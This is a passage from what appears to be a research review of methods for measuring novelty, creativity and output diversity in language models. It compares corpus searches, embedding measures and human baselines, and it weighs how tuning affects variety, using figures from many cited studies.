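McCoy and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-2 in 2023 with a set of analyses called RAVEN. According to the summary in *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), they found that GPT-2 tended to copy large chunks of its training data, and that its text was less coherent where more of the n-grams were new. In 2024 Merrill and colleagues released Rusty-DAWG, a tool for searching much larger training sets, and used it to compare models' n-grams with those in human writing.

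The share of new n-grams depends heavily on n. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used n-grams of four to six words, because nearly all shorter ones had already appeared in the training data and nearly all longer ones had not. In stories by the tuned model OLMo-7B-Instruct, 17% of 4-grams, 42% of 5-grams and 68% of 6-grams were new.

Saakyan and colleagues measured novelty without choosing a fixed sequence length. For each word in a phrase, their program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus, then calculates how often the corpus continues that run with the same word. Combining these probabilities gives a perplexity, which is higher for less familiar phrases.

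Exact matching is easy to defeat. A 20-word sentence contains sixteen 5-grams. If a model copies the sentence but changes one word in the middle, five of them (31%) become new. If it changes every fifth word, all sixteen become new, although 16 of the 20 words are unchanged. Rare names and spelling mistakes have the same effect. A story with a familiar plot would have a 5-gram novelty of 100% if a name absent from the earlier text, such as Zelphine, appeared in every run of five words.

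### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured how much of a text they could piece together from passages on the web. They began with L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that do not belong to any matching passage of L words or more. Their Creativity Index adds up this share over a range of lengths:

Creativity Index = uniq(5) + uniq(6) + uniq(7) + …

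If a 20-word text contains one copied run of eight words, its L-uniqueness is 0.6 for lengths 5 to 8 and 1 for longer ones, so the sum from 5 to 12 is 6.4. A 20-word text with two separate copied runs of five words scores 0.5 at length 5 and 1 after that, for a sum of 7.5. The second text contains more copied words but gets the higher score, because the index penalises long matches more than short ones.

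The search is fast because it reuses earlier matches instead of testing every phrase separately. If words 1 to 8 match a web page, words 2 to 8 must match it too, so the program can continue from there. The number of searches is at most twice the number of words in the text. The program can also accept near matches, in which the words differ but have similar embeddings.

Lu and colleagues compared excerpts from books, modern poems and famous speeches with continuations by five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. They searched for matches in RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. When only exact matches counted, the human index was 52% higher than the models' for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no clear difference. When near matches also counted, the gap for novels grew to 103%, which suggests that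 some of the models' new phrases were close to existing ones.

The human texts came mostly from professional authors and famous speakers, so the gap is weak evidence of how models compare with ordinary writers. The gap may also be slightly too large. Many of the human texts were already on the web, and each would have scored zero against a copy of itself, so Lu and colleagues had to remove every document that copied, quoted or cited the text they were scoring. But documents that quote a speech probably also share its subject and vocabulary, so removing them may have eliminated some chance matches too.

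Across GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo, tuning lowered the index by 30% on average when only exact matches counted, but by only 9% when near matches counted too. Most of the loss therefore seems to be in wording, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a style that people prefer. They attribute the drop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the comparison can't isolate that stage, because tuning OLMo, for example, also included supervised fine-tuning.

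In a side analysis, the researchers counted how many web documents they needed to account for half of a text's words. They needed about 13 for a model's text and 41 for a person's, so the models' familiar phrases were concentrated in fewer sources.

### Finding the nearest training passage

Even near matches can miss a passage that expresses the same idea in an entirely different way. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, search for similar meaning instead, and treat an output as new if nothing in the training data comes close to it. Their method has four steps:

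1. Split the training data into chunks of 512 tokens and turn each one into an embedding.
2. Retrieve the 100 chunks whose embeddings are closest to that of the output.
3. Split the output and these chunks into passages of equal length, between 50 and 500 tokens. Find the best match for each passage of the output with ColBERTv2, a model that compares texts token by token.
4. Divide these scores by the average score of human text that is not in the training data, and take the median.

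A result below 1 means the output is further from the training data than human text is. The last step is necessary because new human writing also resembles something in a large corpus, and how closely it does so varies with length and subject.

The researchers tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When the models wrote without any text to continue, their output was closer to the training data than human writing was. The gap generally narrowed as the passages grew from 50 to 500 tokens, although the tuned SmolLM2 models did not follow this trend at 450 and 500 tokens. When the models continued the first 1,000 tokens of a human document, SmolLM's text was about as novel as the human author's, and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel.

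Tuned versions of SmolLM2 were more novel than the base versions on school mathematics, factual questions and rewriting tasks. Smaller SmolLM2 models were also more novel than larger ones. The researchers link this to earlier evidence from Merrill and colleagues and others that larger models memorise more.

The effect of tuning may be partly an artefact of the corpus. One factual question asked how many people were in the model's family. The base version of the larger SmolLM2 model replied that it had no comment, and scored 4.18. The tuned version apologised and explained that it was an AI, and scored 0.52. This is a stock chatbot reply, but it counted as novel because the corpus contained only the text used to train the base model, not the examples used in tuning. Searching the tuning data as well might remove some of the apparent gain.

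Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers to the mathematics and factual questions, since nonsense would also be far from the training data. This makes the scores more meaningful but the comparison between base and tuned models less even, because their averages cover different problems. The larger SmolLM2 base model solved 394 of the mathematics problems, while its tuned version solved at least 649.

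The researchers also asked one person to pick the more novel or creative answer in each of 149 pairs of correct answers, without knowing which model had written them. The person's choices agreed with the metric 83% of the time. This gives the metric some support, but a single reader's preference for fuller answers could have produced much of the agreement.

### Comparing stories by feature

The reference corpus can also consist of other answers to the same prompt. *GENIE* (2026) uses a population of stories that models wrote from one prompt, and its unit of comparison is the answer to a question about a story, such as where it takes place. A language model writes about 17 questions per prompt and assigns each to one of six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere or style. Another model answers the questions for every story and rates how similar the answers are.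 For a population of m stories, the novelty of story d on question q is

novelty(d, q) = (1/m) × Σ [1 − similarity(answer for d, answer for story i)]

The scores for all the questions about a feature are then averaged, which gives each story six scores instead of one.

Suppose 70 of 100 stories in the population take place in a lighthouse, and the judge gives a similarity of 1 to matching settings and 0 to all others. Another lighthouse story would score 0.30 for setting. A story in a salt mine would score 1.00 if no other story used one, and 0.99 if one did. The score measures how unusual a setting is, but it barely distinguishes the first use of an idea from the second.

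To validate the measure, the researchers took 100 stories written by tuned models and had a language model change one feature at a time. They also had each story paraphrased three times with its content unchanged. A good measure of content should change when a story is edited but not when it is paraphrased. The table shows how much the measure changed in each case, in standard deviations.

| Change to the story | GENIE | Embedding distance | Creativity Index | NoveltyBench classifier |
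|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 0.69 |

The Creativity Index responded more strongly to a paraphrase than to a new plot, even though this version accepted near matches. This version searched the population of stories rather than the web, so the exact figures may not hold for a web search. The NoveltyBench classifier also responded more strongly to paraphrases than to any change of content. *GENIE* describes embedding distance as robust to paraphrase, but embedding distance responded twice as strongly to a paraphrase as to a new plot.

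People checked the parts of the method separately. On 3,000 pairs of answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 between human raters and 0.66 between the raters and the model that judged similarity. The study did not ask readers whether the highest-scoring stories seemed new to them. The population contained only stories by models, so a plot familiar to any reader of fiction could score well if models seldom use it.

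The measure qualifies the results from NoveltyBench, where keeping earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one closed nearly all of the gap in variety between models and people. *GENIE* tested the same method on stories and found that it raised novelty by only 0.03 for setting and 0.02 for plot. By comparison, deliberately rewriting a story's setting raised its score by 0.14, and rewriting its plot by 0.05. Most of the new stories therefore differed from the model's previous answer but were not much more unusual among models' stories as a whole.

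### Whether new text is any good

A string of random words is new by almost any of these measures. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore combine originality, o, which is the share of n-grams missing from the training data, with quality, q, which GPT-4o rates on a scale that they convert to run from 0 to 1. Their score is the harmonic mean:

novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an output with 0.5 on each measure scores 0.5. An ordinary average would give both outputs 0.5.

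The evaluation used 250 prompts for each of three tasks. The base model received five examples with each prompt. The table compares OLMo-7B with its tuned version using 5-grams and gives the combined score for human answers from the same datasets.

| Task | Quality, base | Quality, tuned | New 5-grams, base | New 5-grams, tuned | Combined score, tuned | Combined score, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
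| Finishing a story | 0.77 | 0.85 | 37% | 42% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 0.39 | 0.62 | 41% | 71% | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Solving a problem with everyday objects | 0.46 | 0.62 | 52% | 56% | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The tuned model's lead over people in poetry is doubtful. Only 46% of the 6-grams in the human lines were missing from the corpus, compared with 80% in the human solutions to practical problems. The corpus may already have contained some of the human poems, which would have lowered their novelty scores because they were being compared with themselves.

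On all three tasks, the tuned model wrote more new n-grams than the base model, whereas Lu and colleagues found that tuning reduced originality. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the choice of corpus explains the difference, since they searched the model's training data, including its tuning data, and Lu and colleagues searched the web. The five examples given to the base model might also have led it towards more conventional phrasing. The increase in new n-grams came from one pair of models. The revised version of the paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), attributes the benefit of tuning to better quality, but found that a better base model of the same size, OLMo-2 7B, raised originality.

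The choice of n also changes how much quality affects the combined score, because a harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower of its two parts. With 4-grams, the tuned model's stories had a quality of 0.85 and an originality of 0.17, so perfect quality would raise the combined score only from 0.28 to 0.29. With 6-grams, originality was 0.68, and perfect quality would raise the score from 0.76 to 0.81. The quality ratings are also approximate, correlating with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62.

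A combined score is useful because raising the temperature can increase novelty while lowering quality. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, OLMo-7B wrote more and more new n-grams, but the combined score stopped rising once the loss of quality outweighed the gain in novelty. The best temperature differed between tasks.

Saakyan and colleagues tested more directly whether new phrases are creative. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and had OLMo 7B and OLMo-2 32B each write 25 passages from summaries of them. Three professional writers then read each passage and marked whether individual phrases made sense on their own, made sense in context and were novel. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. Including a smaller follow-up on newer models, 26 writers supplied 8,618 ratings of 2,783 phrases.

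An increase of one standard deviation in a phrase's n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that writers rated it creative. But among the quarter of phrases with the highest n-gram novelty, 91% of the ratings were not "creative". The writers marked only 7% of all phrases as novel, so most phrases in any group would not be rated creative. This makes the 91% weaker evidence against the metric than it may seem. A better reason for caution is that a quarter of the creative phrases had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional disconnection and how it caused the problems with his partner.

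The models' more novel phrases also tended to fit their context less well. For each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty, the odds that a phrase made sense in context fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2, but did not change for human writing. In the follow-up study, four writers read five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that a phrase was judged creative were about half as high for these models as for human writing. One phrase from GPT-5 described morning blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which was highly unusual but did not work in its context.

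In a separate dataset, GPT-5's count of novel phrases and the Creativity Index each predicted which of two passages expert writers preferred. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of preference by 1.88 for GPT-5's count and 1.66 for the index, a difference too small to show that either is clearly better. GPT-5 was much worse at finding phrases that did not fit their context, so its count can't replace a separate check on quality.

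### Gaps in the corpus

Corpus searches work best for models with public training data, which most leading models lack. If part of the training data is missing from the corpus, copied text can count as new. Lu and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4, which was trained on private data and on web pages newer than their corpus. They built a substitute corpus from the output of three other models, and the human index was 30% higher than GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4 writes more like other models than people do, but not that it copies more earlier text. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) avoids the need for a corpus by scoring how improbable an answer is given its prompt and how well the prompt can be inferred from the answer. However, an improbable answer can still be a copy.

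A search of an incomplete corpus is most likely to miss copying from rare sources. Suppose the corpus contains a random half of the training documents. A sentence that appeared in ten training documents has only a 0.1% chance of being absent from the corpus, while a sentence that appeared in one has a 50% chance. The search would almost always find a copied cliché but miss about half of the sentences the model copied from a single obscure author.

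A larger corpus makes the same text look less original. Padmakumar and colleagues scored their human answers against two collections, the Pile and the larger Dolma. For lines of poetry, 51% of the 5-grams were missing from the Pile and 36% from Dolma. For practical problems, the figures were 75% and 60%. A model trained on the Pile could therefore seem more original than one trained on Dolma even if their outputs were identical. The researchers compared each model with human answers scored against that model's training corpus, which reduces this problem when the corpus doesn't already contain those answers.

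## Comparing outputs with people's and with other models'

A diversity score needs a human reference to show whether a model's answers vary less than people's would. Corpus searches only show whether someone has written a phrase before. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 recent models included a river. This could be mode collapse, or the models could be reproducing a human habit, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The diversity score would be the same whether 80% of people would also use a river or only 20% would, but in the second case the models would have lost most of the variety.

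### Many people, one answer each

When 100 people each ask a chatbot for a metaphor, they get 100 draws from the same distribution instead of the 100 metaphors they would have written themselves. A set of model responses should therefore be compared with responses from many people, each answering once.

One person answering many times is a poor substitute. Suppose 40% of people always think of a river first, 30% a thief, 20% a debt and 10% a loom. Two people chosen at random will differ in

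1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 70%

of cases, but one person who always gave a first thought would never differ. In practice, people remember their earlier answers and avoid repeating them, so one writer might produce ten ideas in ten attempts. Neither result tells us the 70%. A person writing a list is more like a model that can see its previous answers.

Many human datasets contain several answers from each person. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) had about seven advertising slogans from each of 95 people. They drew people at random and then took one slogan from each, so that the most prolific writers wouldn't dominate the baseline.

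### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat from 37,426 short English requests in WildChat, which also supplied most of NoveltyBench's prompts. GPT-4o identified 26,070 of the requests as allowing many good answers. Creative writing appears in 58% of these and brainstorming in 15%. For the main tests, the researchers took 100 prompts that people had confirmed were open-ended and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They reported 25 of the models in detail.

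In 79% of the response sets from a single model, the average embedding similarity was above 0.8. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max the most similar pair. The lower end of that range is not evidence of shared ideas, because even answers with different ideas score about 0.7 on these prompts. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt from the 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if each model gave answers unlike any other model's and, by Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation, about 22 if the models were interchangeable. By this measure, the models are closer to distinct than to interchangeable.

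The study collected no human answers to its prompts, so it cannot show that people would have varied more. It did collect human judgments of the models' answers. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers, for 31,250 judgments in all. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Jiang and colleagues then compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, 6 reward models and 4 language-model judges. These scores agreed less with the human ratings for answers that people rated about equally and for answers on which people disagreed.

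Some of that drop was inevitable, because even an excellent judge has little to detect when answers barely differ in quality, and an average of 25 ratings still contains some noise. A fairer test would check how well one person's ratings predict the other 24 on the same answers. The finding still matters for quality-adjusted diversity, because a reward model that gives unequal scores to equally good answers will discount some of them, and training on its scores will favour the rest.

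### The same prompts in 2026

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested 18 models on 279 Infinity-Chat prompts, with at least 30 usable answers from each model to each prompt. The models included GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between two answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models, and 0.895 between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. The researchers combined the three figures into a normalised similarity:

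N = (random − between) / (random − within) = 0.905

In raw distance, answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from the same model. The value of 0.905 is still close to 1, which would mean that different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model. It is that high only because the random pairs mostly answer different prompts and are therefore very far apart.

Qiu and colleagues use N mainly to rank 25 measures. In their ranking, models are most alike in overall meaning, much less alike in wording (0.341 for BLEU), and least alike in how they open and close an answer (about 0.1).

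The researchers compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open models. Individual models became more repetitive, as the distance between answers from the same model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly. The distance between answers from different models rose on 14 of the 21 measures that changed clearly. Measures of meaning disagreed. Embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, while distance rose by 9.6% on a score that matches answers sentence by sentence. On 90 pairs of answers, sentence matching correlated at 0.61 with people's judgments of meaning, compared with 0.42 for whole-answer embeddings. The evidence that each model repeats itself more is therefore stronger than the evidence that different models are converging. Model sizes and designs also changed between releases, so the study can't show what caused either trend.

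These 18 models were mostly small. Schaeffer and colleagues included larger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but asked only for metaphors. Across 12 topics, responses from the same model were, on average, about as similar as Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models. Individual models varied less on time, the best-known example of repetition, than on any of the other 11 topics.

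### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists have long studied creativity with tests of divergent thinking, in which people give many possible answers instead of a single correct one. In the Alternative Uses Test, they name unusual uses for an object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start with a given word and produce a chain of up to 20 associations. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

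Researchers can score originality by asking people to rate each answer or by measuring how rarely other people give it. They can also score it automatically using distances between embeddings. When the task is to suggest alternative uses for an object, the score is the distance between the object and the suggested use. When the task is to list unrelated words, it is the distance between the listed words.

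Embedding scores don't account for how many others gave the same answer. If 100 respondents all suggest turning a hammer into a wind chime, each gets the same high score. Scoring answers by how rare they are among people can also miss repetition. If 1% of people suggest a wind chime, a model that suggests one every time will get a high average originality score even though its answers never vary.

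Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, found this pattern on all three tests. They tested 102 people and 22 models, and based the main comparison on seven models from different developers. They measured variety across a group by joining each respondent's answers to a prompt into one text, then averaging the embedding distance between respondents' texts.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
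|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two tests and slightly lower on the third, but their answers were more similar to one another than people's were on all three.

Part of the gap between models and people on alternative uses comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halves the gap. Form does not explain the whole difference between models and people, because there is a gap of about the same size on the test of unrelated words, where every respondent lists ten nouns.

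The statistical tests overstate how certain the result is, because they treat pairs of respondents as independent. The result is clear for these seven models, but seven is a small sample to generalise from.

Using models from several developers instead of one added almost no variety. Five Llama models had an average distance of 0.441 on a longer list of objects, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers. A system prompt that asked for bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score raised the distance on alternative uses from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Even a prompt that asked for bland, unoriginal answers raised it, to 0.492. *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar difference between individual and group results. Some prompts made single ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

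### Crowding relative to people

People's ideas overlap too, and by how much depends on the task. Azad and Baten therefore measure crowding, the average similarity between two outputs, for people and for a model on the same task. If κ_H is the crowding among people and κ_A is the crowding among the model's outputs, then

Δ = max(0, κ_A − κ_H)

ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H)

Δ is how much more crowded the model's outputs are than people's, and ρ is the model's diversity as a share of people's. When ρ is 1 or more, the model adds no crowding. For smartphone slogans, crowding was about 0.60 for people (κ_H) and about 0.93 for GPT-5.4 (κ_A). Diversity is 1 minus crowding, so ρ was about 0.07/0.40, or 0.18.

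The human answers came from 87 people who wrote very short stories, 109 who suggested uses for five objects, and the 95 slogan writers. Each model generated 50 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1. The table gives ρ.

| Task and measure of similarity | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, full text | 0.372 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Stories, plot summary | 0.509 | 0.594 | 0.519 |
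| Alternative uses, embeddings | 0.526 | 0.309 | 0.645 |
| Alternative uses, same use or not | 0.866 | 0.715 | 0.938 |
| Slogans, embeddings | 0.179 | 0.673 | 0.660 |

Every model gave less varied answers than people did on every task. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, and it looks much smaller when answers are compared only on whether they suggest the same use.

A model can repeat itself a lot even when the ratio is near 1. Suppose two people suggest the same use 5% of the time. A model with a ρ of 0.866 would repeat a use in 1 − 0.866 × 0.95 = 18% of pairs. Inverting these rates gives an effective number of 20 uses for people and fewer than 6 for the model. Researchers should therefore report κ_H and κ_A along with ρ.

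Azad and Baten also estimate that if X other people use the same model, each user loses a share 1 − exp(−XΔ) of the value of being distinctive to crowding. For GPT-5.4's slogans, where Δ is 0.331, ten other users would remove 96% of that value. The formula treats Δ as the extra chance that two outputs clash. This is reasonable when outputs either suggest the same use or don't, but a rise of 0.33 in average embedding similarity does not mean that an extra third of pairs clash.

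Results depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Azad and Baten added one of 32 personality profiles to each request, ρ rose in eight of nine cases, and for GPT-5.4's slogans it rose from 0.179 to 0.927. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, compared varied sets of personas with random ones. On Infinity-Chat prompts, answers from Gemma-4-31B-it were nearly twice as far apart with the most varied personas as with random ones.

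### Repeated plots

To test whether models repeat plots as well as phrasing, Azad and Baten had GPT-5.4 summarise every human and model story in the table in one sentence, then measured how similar the summaries were. ρ rose for all three models but stayed below 0.6. Some of the crowding in the full stories therefore came from the prose, but much of it remained in the plot summaries.

The test uses only three prompts, each asking for a story of about 100 words. One, about a parachute that won't open, leaves little room for different plots, although it limits people and models alike. Similarity between summaries also can't show which plot elements recur. Two stories could share an unusual twist and still have quite different summaries. A more direct method would list the events in each story and count how many other stories written for the same prompt contain each event.

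### From a model's outputs to its users' work

People often edit a model's answer or take only an idea from it, so their finished work may be more varied than the model's own outputs. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for a population in which a share x of people use a model:

D(x) = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_A + 2x(1 − x) D_HA

A repetitive model can slightly increase a group's variety while few people use it, because its ideas differ from those of people working alone. Suppose the average distance is 0.60 between two people working alone (D_H), 0.30 between two people using the model (D_A), and 0.65 between one of each (D_HA). The group's diversity, measured as the average distance over all pairs, is then 0.60 when nobody uses the model, 0.604 when 20% of people do, 0.55 at 50% and 0.30 at 100%.

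The researchers collected 50 texts for each of eight tasks under several ways of working, and mixed the texts to simulate different levels of model use. Half the tasks asked for a scientific hypothesis and half for a story of three to five sentences. Diversity fell most steeply when people copied the model's answer unchanged. When the model only suggested ideas and people did the writing, hypotheses were more varied at full use than without the model, and stories were slightly less varied. The similarity among a model's own outputs therefore predicts the similarity among its users' texts well only if they copy most of what it writes.

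### Weak human baselines

A human baseline can be misleading if it comes from too few writers or from writers who are too alike. NoveltyBench used eight writers from one institution, and Azad and Baten had only 20 to 35 human stories per prompt. In a small group, a few unusual writers can shift the average. People with similar backgrounds are likely to give similar answers, which makes a model look more varied by comparison.

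Effort and instructions also affect these comparisons. In the slogan study, people had three minutes to write as many slogans as they could, while the models wrote one per request. A slogan drawn at random from a person's list is often a later and less obvious idea. Comparing the models with each person's first slogan would have been fairer and might have narrowed the gap.

Careless answers can make the human baseline less diverse, if people in a hurry write the most obvious idea, or more diverse, if they write something off-topic. Wenger and Kenett excluded 12 of their 114 participants for finishing in under five minutes or failing attention checks. They also compared the rest with people who had taken the same tests in person before language models were widely used. The earlier groups scored higher for individual originality on all three tests. As a group, they were more varied on the alternative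 uses test but less varied on the other two, so low effort by online participants does not explain why people differed more than models.

Online participants may also use AI to write their answers, which, if undetected, makes models look closer to people than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small human pilot on three prompts but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. With the distances in the example above, the formula for mixed populations gives a "human" sample a diversity of 0.55 instead of 0.60 if the model wrote half the answers, and 0.42 if it wrote 80%.

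Using answers collected before language models became common avoids this problem, but Wenger and Kenett point out that models may have trained on public datasets of such answers. This could make the models' answers unusually similar to those particular people's. New answers written under supervision would avoid both problems, but they cost more to collect.

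## Base and tuned models compared

Tuned models vary less than people do, but comparing them with people cannot show that tuning is the cause, because the base model may already have been repetitive. The direct test is to give the same prompts to a base model and its tuned version. This is harder than it sounds, and two of the best-known studies instead compared one kind of tuned model with another.

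### Summaries and essays

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured output diversity before and after preference tuning by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts, sampled at a temperature of 1. The models had already gone through SFT before preference tuning, so the diversity tests include no base model. The main results come from LLaMA 7B, but the published exact scores are for OPT, an older model family. The table shows the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters.

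| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, preference-tuned | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction minus entailment | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The preference-tuned model wrote almost the same summary every time it was given the same post. Its distinct n-gram score was close to that of sixteen identical summaries, which is about 1/16 (0.06). Its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. In LLaMA 7B, preference tuning also sharply reduced the variety of wording and meaning for a single post, and slightly reduced it between posts. The contradiction score did not differ meaningfully.

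Repetition does little harm in this task, because every summary of a post should have the same content. The preference-tuned LLaMA model also beat the human-written summaries more often than the SFT model did, with GPT-4 as judge. On general instructions, where variety would matter more, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity in early experiments. They suspect that their metrics work poorly on long answers. The study shows that preference tuning can make outputs nearly identical, but it is weak evidence about the effect on stories or ideas.

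Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied what people write with a model's help. Their 38 writers produced essays of about 370 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. They wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with the base model GPT-3 and 100 with the tuned model InstructGPT. Writers could press a key to get five continuations, then accept, edit or reject them. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it. Another model then reduced every essay to its key points.

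| Measure | Alone | With base model | With tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Key points that were unique | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Five-word phrases that were unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The share of unique key points depends on how alike two points must be to count as one, but the tuned model's share was lowest at all four thresholds the researchers tried. The base model made no statistically significant difference to the similarity between essays.

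Writers accepted suggestions from both models about 70% of the time, so the base model's greater variety did not come only from nonsense. The effects are small, partly because people wrote most of each essay themselves, and the model's help did not make their own text less varied. Padmakumar and He matched key points by shared words, so they may have counted some rewordings as new points. The InstructGPT model was much newer than the GPT-3 model, so tuning may not be the only difference between them.

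### Random numbers and games

A task with a known correct distribution lets researchers measure diversity without mistaking nonsense for variety. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They tested the Llama 3.1 base model at 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with four tuned versions of each size. Three were Tulu models, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

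Each model gave 1,500 valid answers. The chi-squared statistic, which measures distance from an even spread, was at least roughly ten times as high for the tuned models as for the base models. The tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models' most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning probably strengthened an existing bias. Raising the temperature did not fix this. Even when the 8B tuned models' next-token entropy matched or exceeded the base model's, their numbers were less evenly spread, apparently because much of the added probability went to tokens that were not valid answers.

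Asking for ten numbers at once changed the result. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models spread their numbers more evenly than the base model, with chi-squared values of 18 to 23, compared with 29 for the base model. They did so by avoiding repeats. The most common number of repeats in a sequence was three for the base model and for a true random generator, but zero for every tuned model. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about 0.15% of the time. A metric that counted distinct numbers would score the tuned models higher because of this mistake.

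West and Potts also had the models play two games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent saw the probability of each move the model might make next and played the best reply to the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the opponent picked one place to search. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70B models.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
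|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games and at both sizes, though it was still far from random. In rock paper scissors, its most likely move typically had a probability of about one-half instead of one-third. The tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. These results show that tuning concentrates probability even when the prompt calls for an even spread, but not whether it also removes ideas.

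### Poems about coffee and sleep

West and Potts tested creative writing with four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, they used five poems each from the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, with a separate contest for each criterion and topic. The table shows how many of the four contests each model won for each criterion.

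| Model | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model beat the tuned models on originality every time, but readers preferred one of its poems overall only once. Its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models. Across all the poems, preference had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training models on preferences like these would reward pleasant poems and give original ones no advantage.

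Four topics is a small sample, although a model with a one-in-three chance of winning each contest would win all four only about 1% of the time. Each contest also counts only the best poem, which favours a model whose poems vary widely in quality. West and Potts did not check the poems against earlier text, and the base model's winning poem on sleep, which uses the word "thy", reads like older verse.

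In the printed examples, Llama-Instruct's poems have clearly less varied openings than the base model's. Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". The base model's ten poems on these topics have ten different openings. The contests did not measure variety within a set because they judged poems one at a time.

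### Simulated people

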